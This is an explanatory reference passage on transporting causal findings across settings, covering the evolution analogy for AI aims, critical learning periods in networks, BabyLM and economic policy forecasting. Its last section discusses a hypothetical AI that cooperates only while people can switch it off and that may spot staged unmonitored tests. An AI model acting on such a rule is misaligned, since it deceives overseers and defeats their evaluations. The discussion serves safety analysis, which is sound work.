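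Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison itself. Brains learn throughout life, so an ancient human and a modern one are the products of separate training runs on different data. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how one trained system responds to new inputs, although people often treat the Stone Age as training and the modern world as deployment. In the diagram, the arrow from change of environment to aims represents new learning in humans, but it would have to represent something else in a model with fixed parameters. If Pope is right, S also points at aims, and we can't infer anything in particular about a model's aims from human aims.

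Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that if aims depend so heavily on the data and conditions of learning, we should worry about developers who keep training more capable models on new data with new methods. That is a fair reason for concern about AI, but it doesn't refute Pope's point about evolution.

It is unclear what happened to human aims. Byrnes reviews the dispute by imagining a demigod, Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago to have high genetic fitness and has now returned to see the result. Most countries have birth rates below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, and people don't offer their life savings to become sperm donors. But most people still want children, and humans haven't gone extinct. Whether Ev should be pleased depends on exactly what she wanted, such as whether descendants without DNA would count.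 We would have to agree on how to measure the outcome in the source, human evolution, before asking whether the result transports.

### Selective breeding as a closer source

Some critics of the analogy propose replacing natural selection with selective breeding. Breeders choose the traits they select for and the conditions their animals live in, much as AI developers choose rewards and training data. This makes the source more similar to the target at two nodes of the diagram, the training signal and the change of environment.

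Dogs are the favorite example. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people deliberately selected for aggression. These exceptions are useful because they show aims changing when the training signal changes, a comparison that human evolution doesn't offer. On this view, careful people who kept breeding for friendliness might get good results well beyond present human abilities.

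Breeding still has the information bottleneck, since a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation and can't adjust a dog's brain directly. If finer updates make aims easier to control, dogs understate how well we can control an AI's aims. But if the bottleneck is what makes animals sincere, dogs overstate how sincere an AI would be. A vastly intelligent dog might also decide to create owners it considered better than us. Dogs can't provide evidence about this because nobody has bred an animal more intelligent than its breeder.

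### How alike selection and gradient steps are

One argument for keeping evolution as a source is that natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically close. Suppose each offspring differs from its parent by a small random mutation with variance σ² in each heritable trait, and leaves descendants in proportion to its fitness f. Over a small enough range, fitness changes almost in a straight line, and the average change in a trait after one generation is about

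σ² × (slope of f) / f

If a parent has fitness 1, the slope is 0.5, and mutations are +0.1 or −0.1, the two kinds of offspring have fitness 1.05 and 0.95. The average change is then (0.1 × 1.05 − 0.1 × 0.95) / 2 = 0.005, which matches the formula's 0.01 × 0.5 / 1. The population moves toward higher fitness, as gradient descent moves a model toward lower error.

Opponents object that evolution and gradient descent are too loosely alike to be called equivalent. Random mutations produce a different kind of noise from random batches of data, and step length follows a different rule. A population can also split into lineages that evolve separately, which is more like many training runs than one. Defenders reply that practical training methods also alter the step length, and that a population that keeps exchanging genes needn't split.

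I don't think so much depends on this dispute as either side's effort suggests.

Even a complete proof would remove only the selection node at the outer optimizer, leaving those at inner learning and information per update. The formula describes how genomes change, but most of a brain's knowledge and desires come from later learning. The formula also gives an average over many offspring. With billions of traits and a limited number of offspring, random variation obscures the slope in most directions, whereas gradient descent calculates the slope for every parameter.

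### Testing the conclusion about a jump

Pope attributes the human jump to culture. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it, and only changes in the genome accumulate. Culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one in 10,000 of these survives in the culture, culture accumulates roughly 100,000 updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. This comparison is only a rough illustration because it counts updates without measuring how much each one is worth.

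In the diagram, the causal path to the jump runs through inheritance, and S points to inheritance because AI models learn from human writing from the start. Pope argues that developers could repeat the human jump only by giving an inner learner about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process and then leaving it unsupervised. The nearest experiments he cites used 10 to 40 times as much compute in the inner loop, and later researchers got similar results after removing almost all of that inner-loop compute. Reusing the compute spent on earlier models would also add little, because if each model takes ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest.

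Mowshowitz doubts that the ratio has to be anywhere near a billion. Pope leaves open two routes to rapid progress, AI systems doing AI research and AI systems gathering their own training data, and Mowshowitz thinks both look very much like people working out how to teach other people. Pope expected a smaller jump from them than from culture, but Mowshowitz replies that many copies of an AI researcher, working in parallel at machine speed, could accelerate progress by orders of magnitude. Both routes pass through inheritance. Starting from human writing removes one bottleneck, but another could disappear later, when models begin to build on their own discoveries.

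Mowshowitz also argues that the human jump must be some evidence about AI, because we would surely expect something different from AI if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, with people consciously maximizing their genetic fitness. This is right if such a history was possible. But if culture made the jump inevitable, as Pope believes, it would have happened whether or not learning systems generally tend to jump, so it is no evidence about that tendency.

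How strongly the jump supports the general tendency therefore depends on how sure we are of the cultural explanation. Suppose we give the tendency a 20% chance beforehand. Assume that it would certainly have produced a jump, and that without it there would have been a jump only if culture alone was enough. If we are 80% sure that culture was enough, the probability of the tendency rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or 24%. If we are only 30% sure, it rises to 45%.

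There are good reasons not to be very sure of Pope's account. Animals already pass things on without genes, through teaching, imitation and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which suggests considerable capacity for imitation. If the channel was already there, something else may have set off the jump, perhaps fire, symbolic language or the first ideas that spread reliably from person to person. Modern children's superior learning doesn't settle the question, because people have since evolved alongside culture for thousands of generations. Defenders of the account answer that these older channels carry far less than speech and don't allow steady improvement, which seems true of beaver dams.

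Byrnes thinks Pope describes only part of what culture does. Progress requires people to generate and share ideas, but also to select the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. When Byrnes wrote, he judged that publicly available models couldn't do this to any significant degree, partly because they didn't permanently correct their own knowledge as people do, but he expected future models to be able to. His judgment was about particular models, so analysts have to recheck it as models change.

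A jump in capability still wouldn't show that alignment fails to follow. Byrnes's reason for expecting failure is that capability changes the environment, which then affects aims. Human knowledge created options such as video games and hormonal birth control that nothing in our evolution had prepared us for, and experiments correct false beliefs but not aims. He also reviews the opposing argument that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can already object to one, and a model that has learned such preferences might apply them to things it can't yet do. Supervision also matters, since Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, while AI developers can check on their models more often.

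### One history without an experiment

All of this evidence comes from a single history that nobody can repeat. No experiment varied language or genome size among our ancestors. Brain size, speech, cooperation and the use of fire changed within the same lineage, so we can't separate their effects as we could with trials in several cities. People return to the human case because it is what Soares calls the "one real example of intelligence being developed", but a single example can support only limited conclusions.

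Other species provide some variation. Their behavior has mostly stayed close to what serves reproduction, which suggests that a large mismatch needs something peculiar to humans. But we can't tell from them which peculiarity is responsible, because the jump happened only once.

If evolution and gradient descent share a mechanism, evolution should also predict other things about neural networks. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* collects some candidates. For example, attackers usually beat defenders when researchers try to protect models against inputs designed to fool them, and arms races are common in nature. But resemblances that people noticed afterwards are weak support for a shared mechanism, and a prediction made before the experiment would be better.

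### Facts that would settle the nodes

Most of the selection nodes concern facts about training that researchers could investigate without learning anything more about human prehistory.

| Selection node | What researchers would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Outer optimizer | Whether evolutionary search and gradient descent give models the same aims when both adjust the same parameters on the same task |
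| Training signal | Which unintended aims would score as well as the intended one in every training case |
| Information per update | Whether aims change when a small "genome" has to generate all the parameters |
| Inner learning | How much a model improves through learning outside gradient descent, and whether this alters its aims |
| Inheritance | Whether models keep their own discoveries and build on them, and how much faster they then improve |
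| Change of environment | Whether developers go on testing and retraining a model as it gains new options |
| Aims | Whether new surroundings can change what a model pursues while its parameters stay fixed |

Researchers could run several of these experiments on small models, but they would again have to establish whether the results hold in larger ones. Measuring a model's aims is also harder than measuring its loss, because different aims can produce the same behavior. If all the doors are red and nothing else is, a model that pursues red things behaves exactly like one that pursues doors until researchers test them with a blue door.

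Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing models pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he hasn't specified the thresholds. He expects models to keep improving on alignment tests before the turn, so good scores wouldn't persuade him.

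## From human development to trained models

Some critics of the evolution analogy compare gradient descent to learning within a lifetime and suggest looking at children instead. A child's brain changes its connections as it learns, much as gradient descent changes a network's parameters.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that engineers write, learning over a lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained model. Evolution has no counterpart in training, because engineers do the designing. Byrnes notes that people invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves, just as the Wright brothers built an airplane without breeding generations of flying machines. He thinks automated search suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers,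 and is less suited to learning algorithms, which take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles.

There is also more evidence about childhood than about evolution, since billions of people have grown up and researchers can watch it happen. Children encounter the things they come to value, such as friends and dogs, whereas our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not favor those who cared about it.

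A source that more closely resembles the target isn't necessarily reassuring. Byrnes says he has no idea whether AI developed this way would be easier or harder to make safe. He also stresses that people learn while they think. Someone working on a hard question for ten minutes may need what they learned in the first five minutes during the last five, whereas the language model GPT-3 answered questions with fixed parameters.

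### How values form within a lifetime

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory as an account of this process. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers an innate reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. In this theory, a value is an influence on decisions, built up by past rewards and activated by certain contexts.

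Reward can therefore shape what people want without being what they want. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family. If models form values in the same way, their aims depend on what they were doing when they received rewards, and we can't infer those aims from the reward function alone.

In a selection diagram for value formation (original to this reference), arrows run from a learner's innate rewards, experiences and learning rule to its values. When the source is a child and the target is a model, the selection node S points to all three causes. People differ in upbringing and culture, so comparing them can reveal how experience affects values. But they all have human bodies and broadly similar innate rewards, so overlap fails for those variables even with billions of human examples.

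A snake with human intelligence that grew up in a human family would probably not acquire human values, because it would find different things rewarding. Innate rewards also change with age. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behavior genetics, gives the example of sex drive rising at puberty. Engineers choose a model's rewards and need not copy a child's.

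Children also learn from people who can refuse to play with them or punish them. Most adults have roughly as much power as their neighbors but far more than animals, which people often treat much worse. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that social norms and institutions don't constrain AI systems as they do people. If concern for others depends on such constraints, a model may lack this support factor. But concern can't depend entirely on constraints, because some people care deeply about animals that have no power over them.

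Children and models also differ in whether they have a body and in the order of their experience. Parents point at things as they name them, and a child can pick them up, while a model trained only on text gets just the words. Children also hear simple sentences before complicated ones. Researchers have tested the effects of timing directly by changing when a network receives certain data.

### Critical periods in vision

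A critical period is a stage of development during which a temporary problem can do permanent damage. If surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the eye may never see sharply. Biologists usually attribute critical periods to chemical changes that control how easily the brain can rewire itself. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, so researchers can use them to test whether learning alone can produce the effect.

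Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to recognize objects in pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. At first they blurred the pictures by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the data), they switched to sharp pictures and trained every network for another 160 epochs.

Networks recovered if the blur ended early enough. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, their error stayed much higher than normal, up to three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm during the early phase of rapid learning and little or none later. Kittens deprived of sight in one eye show a similar pattern.

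Networks recovered fully from a period of training on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred pictures learns that pictures have no fine detail, while a network trained on noise learns nothing about pictures.

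They traced the damage with Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output depends on each parameter. If a parameter has Fisher information F, changing it by a small amount δ shifts the output in proportion to F × δ². Total Fisher information rose quickly early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving. In a network that had seen only blurred pictures, it was concentrated in the top layer. If the blur ended early, much of it moved to the middle layers, but after the early phase its distribution across layers hardly changed.

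The effect appeared in several kinds of network and was stronger in deeper ones. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports something like a lazy eye in networks with two inputs. The longer one input was blurred at the start of training, the worse the network's final performance, even though both inputs were clear by the end.

Early blur may not always be harmful. Infants see poorly at first, and *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a hypothesis by Vogelsang and colleagues that this poor vision helps the brain learn to combine information from larger areas. The hypothesis may be compatible with the network experiments, where brief blur did little lasting damage.

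### Critical periods in language

People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well. Adults who stop hearing their first language keep it, but children can lose theirs. Korean-born adoptees in France didn't recognize Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) looked for both effects in two small language models. They trained the models on 600 million tokens per language for six epochs. Some models learned English together with German or Finnish, and others learned English after German or Finnish.

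Models that started English early learned it no better than those that started late, and often slightly worse, unlike people, who learn a language better when they start early. In a further experiment with the order reversed, models that learned English first forgot almost all of it after switching to another language. Extending training to 48 epochs per language didn't prevent substantial forgetting.

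The researchers then made the models less able to change after the first language, by training them to minimize

loss on the second language + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as parameters move away from their values at the end of training on the first language, especially parameters with high Fisher information. As a simplified example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and that θ = 0 is best for the first language and θ = 1 for the second. Minimizing (θ − 1)² + λθ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty, gives θ = 1 / (1 + λ). With λ = 0, the model adapts completely to the second language and forgets the first. With λ = 1, it stops halfway, and more training doesn't move it further. In the real models, the penalty also preserved much of the first language and limited how well they could learn the second, so both effects seen in humans appeared together.

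The vision and language results suggest different mechanisms. Early blur seems to harm networks because they settle early on features that can't represent fine detail. This mechanism requires only learning, so brains and networks may share it. Learning German first doesn't mislead a network about English in the same way, and the network can probably reuse much of what it learned. In one test, training first on Java, a programming language, helped with English grammar more than training first on most natural languages did.

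Human difficulty with second languages may instead come from brain maturation. In a selection diagram, age of exposure would then affect skill through both earlier learning and maturation, and the selection node S would point at maturation. Constantinescu and colleagues call their evidence for an innate cause weak, and suggest that their models may have had enough capacity to avoid an effect that earlier researchers found in much smaller networks. Text models also can't have a foreign accent, and accent is perhaps the part of language most like early vision.

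### What models can show about children

Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman consider the opposite inference, from models to humans, in their 2022 chapter *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us about Human Language Acquisition*. According to Constantinescu and colleagues, Warstadt and Bowman argue that differences between models and children limit what researchers can learn about human learning from models, and that a result is more likely to generalize if the two are made more alike. Some claims can be tested with less similarity. For example, one model that learns well without a critical period is enough to refute the claim that all successful statistical learners have one.

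The argument from the poverty of the stimulus is harder to test. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar without innate constraints. A model that learned the same grammar would be evidence against this only if it had no important advantage over a child, such as far more text. A model's failure would support his argument only if the model lacked nothing important that children have, such as things to look at and people to talk to.

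A child's success shows that a model can succeed too, but only if the model has everything that helped the child and its other differences don't get in the way. Most children learn to speak, and many become kind adults, but they do so with human rewards and years of correction. Their success proves that some learning process can produce these results, but it doesn't show that gradient descent on text will.

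### Training on a child's share of words

Language models train on far more words than children hear. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) estimate in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that a child is exposed to about 50 million words by age five, and say that current language models typically train on trillions. At that rate, about 10 million words a year, a child would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion.

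In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. One standard test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and measures how often the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%.

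The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Scores were much lower for the rarer constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these, and such models did barely better than chance at forming questions. Wilcox (2025) is more positive and concludes that models can learn robust generalizations from a human-scale dataset, though not yet through cognitively plausible mechanisms.

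Even these models have advantages over a child. The *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explain that the rules allow ten passes through 100 million words, or a billion words in total. That is 20 times what a child hears by age five. Competitors can also choose their own texts, and only about 19% of the best model's training data was transcribed speech.

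Making the data more like a child's hasn't reliably helped:

- GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study that found no consistent benefit for grammar from speech addressed to children in English, French or German.
- Sorting the data by hand from simple to complex didn't consistently improve results. Letting the model's own progress determine what it practiced had a substantial effect, but children may not learn that way.
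- In 2025, competitors could let a larger model correct a smaller one. Scores were still generally higher in the main text-only track, although some models with a teacher beat the organizers' baselines.

Matching the amount of data also removes the selection node at quantity of data, but it makes the one at the learning rule more important. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that with a realistic amount of input, a model's inductive bias dominates the result. Inductive bias is the model's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, which comes from its architecture, optimizer and starting parameters. As a rough illustration, if that bias counts as much as 50 million words of evidence, it makes up half of the total evidence for a model trained on 50 million words, but only 0.005% for one trained on a trillion.

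### Which findings might carry over

Damage from early blur is the best candidate for a shared mechanism, since it appears in animals and in several kinds of network, with similar timing. Difficulty learning a second language late is a poor candidate, because ordinary language models don't reproduce it. The benefits of simple speech, gradual ordering and a teacher's corrections remain doubtful for models, at least in the forms BabyLM researchers have tried.

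For values, the mechanism shared by humans and models would be that reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it. Reinforcement learning does something similar in models, so we can reasonably expect their aims to depend on their training history. But we can't predict from this which aims they will acquire, because their rewards and experiences differ from those of humans, and none of the experiments above measured values.

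The language models kept their first language when later training still included it, and partly kept it when researchers restricted changes to their parameters. Otherwise they lost it. It would therefore be especially risky to assume that values taught early in training will last the way an adult's first language does. Developers would need to check whether those values survive later training.

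## Transport to a system that has not been built

Most transport formulas need data from the target, such as the age distribution of New York, but a system that hasn't been built has nothing to observe. We could do without target data if the target shared each relevant mechanism with at least one source, as in the earlier example with Los Angeles and Chicago, but that is hard to know before the target exists. Economists have long had the same problem with policies that no government has tried.

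### Three policy questions

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak distinguished three tasks. Heckman's *Social Experiments* lists them as evaluating an existing policy, projecting its effects to a different environment, and forecasting the effects of a policy nobody has experienced. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman 2008) numbers them P1, P2 and P3. P1 is the problem of internal validity and P2 is the problem of external validity, "also known as transportability" (Heckman 2023, slides also titled *Econometric Causality*). P3 is the most ambitious, although Heckman notes that policy analysts have to solve it daily.

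A trial that treats a program as a black box is little help with P3. It shows what one package of measures did, but a new policy is a different package. In transport terms, overlap fails for the treatment itself, because no source contains anyone who received the new policy. Heckman proposes modeling the program's mechanisms, so that an analyst can combine parts already studied into something new.

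### The Lucas critique

A mechanism estimated under one policy may not hold under a new one. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. The equations in those models describe people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the equations.

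One of his examples concerns household spending. Suppose people spend 90% of what they regard as their permanent income and save any temporary gains. If temporary changes account for two thirds of the variance in income, a regression of spending on income has a slope of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. If the government then announces a permanent payment of $100 a month, an analyst who relied on that slope would predict that spending rises by $30 a month, but it rises by $90 if people believe the announcement.

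The regression describes the past correctly and would keep forecasting well as long as income kept varying in the same way. Lucas concluded that a model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. In a selection diagram, S would point at the spending rule because the new policy changes that rule. The remedy is to look for mechanisms that the policy does not change, such as people's preference for steady spending, and derive the new rule from those. This is Haavelmo's idea of autonomy again, and Lucas credits Marschak with anticipating much of the criticism.

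### Forecasting a railway before it opened

Daniel McFadden tested this approach on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. At the time, planners relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and in which travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that getting a useful answer about a new railway from such a model was very hard.

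He modeled the choices of individual travelers instead. The model gives each way of getting to work a score, v, based on features such as its cost, travel time and waiting time. An option's share of trips is e^v divided by the sum of e^v over all options. Suppose driving scores 0 and the bus −1.5, so that 82% of people drive and 18% take the bus. A planned train is a new combination of familiar features, so an analyst can score it before anyone has ridden it. If it scores −2, the model predicts that 10% of people will take the train, 74% will drive and 16% will take the bus.

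McFadden's team surveyed travelers in 1972 and 1973, before BART was running, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975.

| | BART's share of work trips |
|---|---|
| Official forecast, 1973 | About 15% |
| McFadden's forecast | 6.3% |
| Outcome, 1975 | 6.2% |

The forecast assumed that people would give a minute or a dollar the same weight on the train as on the bus or in the car, and that these weights would not change after BART opened. Under these assumptions, S points to the available options but not to the rule for choosing among them.

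The team understood that rule less well than the close match suggests. McFadden says they were to some extent "right for the wrong reasons." They overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so underestimated the importance of reaching it by car or bus. They also overestimated how many people would still take the bus. The formula may have contributed to this mistake, because it makes a new train take the same proportion of travelers from cars as from buses, even if the train is mainly a substitute for the bus. Errors can cancel and leave a single total correct, but they might not cancel in another city.

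*Interview with James Heckman* credits McFadden and Richard Quandt with showing by example that economists could forecast demand for goods nobody had used. Forecasts in ordinary practice were much worse. Transfers Magazine (2019) reports that Don Pickrell checked ten federally funded American rail projects in 1989 and found that forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%.

### Forecasting a school subsidy

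Mexico's PROGRESA program, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. The average payment was about $55 a month, a quarter of a typical family's income. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the program and 186 to a control group. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) asked whether data from families who had received no payments could have predicted the program's effect.

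Nobody had varied the price of schooling, so there was no trend to extrapolate. But children who go to school give up wages, and those wages did vary. Suppose a family has $200 a month, and a child could earn another $50. If the family gets a $20 subsidy for sending the child to school, it has $220 if the child goes to school and $250 if the child works. An unsubsidized family with $220 and a child who could earn $30 has the same choice. In general, a subsidy b has the same effect on a family's options as raising its income by b and lowering the child's wage by b. An analyst can therefore learn how families would respond to a subsidy by observing unsubsidized families with the corresponding incomes and wages.

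Todd and Wolpin's actual model is much richer. Parents decide each year whether to have another child and how each child spends its time, while incomes and wages fluctuate. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model using data from the control villages and, before payments began, the treated villages. They report that its predictions closely matched the experimental results. They then used it to evaluate payments that the government had never made, and found a schedule that would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment alone couldn't have shown this because it tested only one schedule. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), again estimates the model without any data from after the program began, according to its abstract.

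The forecast holds fixed how much parents value schooling, and assumes that a peso from the government affects their decision exactly as a peso of wages does. The second assumption is doubtful, because later analysis of data from families who received the grant suggested that it raised enrollment much more than an equal cut in child wages would have. The forecast also takes wages as given, although they might rise if many children stopped working. Todd and Wolpin also had to assume that control families didn't expect to join the program later. They found some support for this, because the model fitted behavior about equally well before the program and during its first year.

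This is a weaker test of foresight than BART, because the experimental results already existed when Todd and Wolpin built their model. Other tests of such models have had mixed results. Todd and Wolpin cite a study of a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire, in which a model of forward-looking workers predicted departures better than a standard statistical model. In a study of young men's careers, a similar model predicted white-collar employment better but blue-collar employment worse.

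### Intervals for a target without data

McFadden knew what the trains would be like, and Todd and Wolpin knew the size of the subsidy. If we know only roughly how a target will differ, a range may be the best we can do. Partial transportability can already provide one without target data, but it usually lets a mechanism marked by S change in any way at all. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, instead limit how far such a mechanism may move. Their method has three steps:

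1. Starting from a complete causal model of the source, the analyst marks the mechanisms that may differ and sets a limit on how much each may change. A second limit applies to the background factors. Together the limits define a set of possible targets.
2. A program searches for one map that converts the source's results under every intervention of interest into predictions for the target. It chooses the map whose error is smallest in the worst target in the set.
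3. The analyst adds up the map's remaining error, the largest possible effect of a changed mechanism and the largest possible effect of changed background factors. The true value lies within that distance of the map's prediction for every target in the set.

Suppose Y = 2X + U in the source, where U averages zero. In the target, the coefficient may differ by up to 0.5 and the average of U by up to 0.2, and the map leaves the source's results unchanged. Setting X to 1 gives an average Y of 2 in the source, so the average in the target is between 1.3 and 2.7. If we set X to 0, the coefficient doesn't matter, and the average in the target is between −0.2 and 0.2.

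The guarantee holds only if the true target is inside the set, which source data can't show. The analyst must also have the right diagram and know which mechanisms may change. The current method requires every equation to be linear, and it treats the source model as exact, so the interval doesn't account for errors in estimating that model.

Felekis and colleagues show that an interval can miss the true value when the limit is too small. In one of their simulations, which uses the s-bow arc from the coin example, the coefficient rose by 0.5 in the target, but the analyst had allowed for a change of only 0.2. The narrower of their two kinds of interval ended at 1.72, below the true value of 1.80. Allowing for a change of 0.5 fixed this, but raising the limit further soon makes the intervals too wide to be useful. At a limit of 1, the other kind of interval was more than ten times as wide as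 the typical value it was supposed to bound.

Observing the target doesn't always reveal the right limit either. In a study of whether tree cover raises oxygen levels in streams near Portland, Oregon, the target stream's surroundings differed from the source's by 1.165, measured on the same scale as the limit. The limit that best fitted observations from the target was 0.2, the smallest value above zero tested, and the resulting narrower interval missed the answer at all four levels of tree cover. The interval contained all four answers once the limit reached 2. Those answers came from a fitted model, because nobody had randomized the tree cover.

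For an AI model a thousand times larger than any the team has tested, the limit on how much the effect can change would have to come from a theory or a guess. In the earlier data filter example, the effect was 3.9 points at a billion parameters, and the largest change between neighboring sizes was 1.3 points. If we assume that no later tenfold increase changes the effect by more than that, the effect at a trillion parameters is between 0 and 7.8 points. This range includes the predictions of all three curves fitted earlier, but it is so wide that it hardly helps the team decide. A sudden change at some larger size could still put the true effect outside the range.

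### Design as control over differences

Researchers comparing existing populations, such as those of New York and Los Angeles, can't control the differences between them and usually have to discover where the selection nodes (S) point. The builders of a new system choose many of the differences themselves. They can remove or weaken a selection node by keeping the data mix and later training the same across model sizes, or by using maximal update parametrization.

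Some differences between the studied system and the planned one can't be removed, because they are the reason for building the new system. A developer who wants a more capable model can't hold capability fixed, and anything that depends on capability may change with it.

Developers also react to forecasts. Suppose a team predicts from small models that a planned model will follow 40% of harmful requests. The developer responds by adding safety training, and the finished model follows 5%. The forecast may have been correct about the original design, but no one can check because that design was never built. Researchers should therefore predict what would happen under a specified design, P(y | do(design = d)), and ideally compare several designs. They can then score the prediction for whichever design the developer builds.

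Choosing the design with the best forecast also tends to select a forecast that is too high. If ten designs are equally good and each forecast has an independent error of about 1 point, the highest forecast will be about 1.5 points too high on average. This could explain part of the disappointing record of American railways. According to Transfers Magazine, the federal government at first ranked proposed projects by forecast ridership relative to cost. That method favors projects whose forecasts are too high, even if the forecasters are honest, and gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

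### Forecasts of models before training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes early forecasts for a frontier model. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI recorded these predictions before training finished. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

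Extrapolating from smaller models would also have wrongly predicted GPT-4's performance on Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model reads about someone who takes a bet and judges whether the decision was right, given the odds. The test questions describe good bets that lost and bad bets that won. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the decision by its result. GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly. Scale had changed something about how models solved the task, rather than just strengthening or weakening a tendency that smaller models had. Nothing in the smaller models' results indicated that this would happen.

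Later forecasts have often used an intermediate measure. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) predicts the probability that a large model will assign to the correct answers on a science test, then converts this into a score using the relation found in smaller and older models. The final model, which has 405 billion parameters, used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small training runs. The forecast was only slightly too low. It assumes that the relation between probability and score is the same in the large model, much as the marker formula assumes that cholesterol has the same effect on heart disease in both cities.

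Forecasting a model is harder when nobody has settled its design. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) extrapolated from existing models and predicted that the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by early 2026. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was roughly right but somewhat high. A forecast for a date also assumes that companies will keep increasing spending and improving methods at a similar rate. Lucas's criticism applies to this assumption, because companies can change their plans when circumstances or policies change.

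### Before and after a system can overpower people

All these forecasts concern abilities, and developers could safely check them by testing the finished model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the most important question, what the system aims to do, can't be safely checked this way. Until some point, an AI system is too weak to overpower people, so they can correct its mistakes. After that point it could overpower them, and they couldn't recover from a serious mistake about its aims. Every test takes place before that point, but the conclusion has to hold after it.

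The selection diagram for this problem is original to this reference. Let O be whether a system could overpower people if it tried, with arrows from both O and the system's aims to its behavior. The selection node S points at O, and O is zero in every source. Overlap therefore fails completely, as it does for model size, but here nobody can safely run the missing experiment. The problem also resembles the Lucas critique. "Cooperate while people can switch you off" is a decision rule for one set of circumstances, and we can't tell from a record of cooperation in those circumstances what the system would do in others.

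The strength of the argument depends on how likely tests are to reveal such a rule. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system cooperates only because it is weak. If such a system would pass every test, then passing 300 tests leaves our estimate at 10%. But if it would fail 1% of tests, its chance of passing all 300 is about 5%, and 300 passes lower our estimate to about 0.5%. Researchers can design tests to provoke failures, for example by making a test look unmonitored. A system capable enough to overpower people might also be better at recognizing a staged opportunity, so a failure rate measured in weaker systems may not apply to it.

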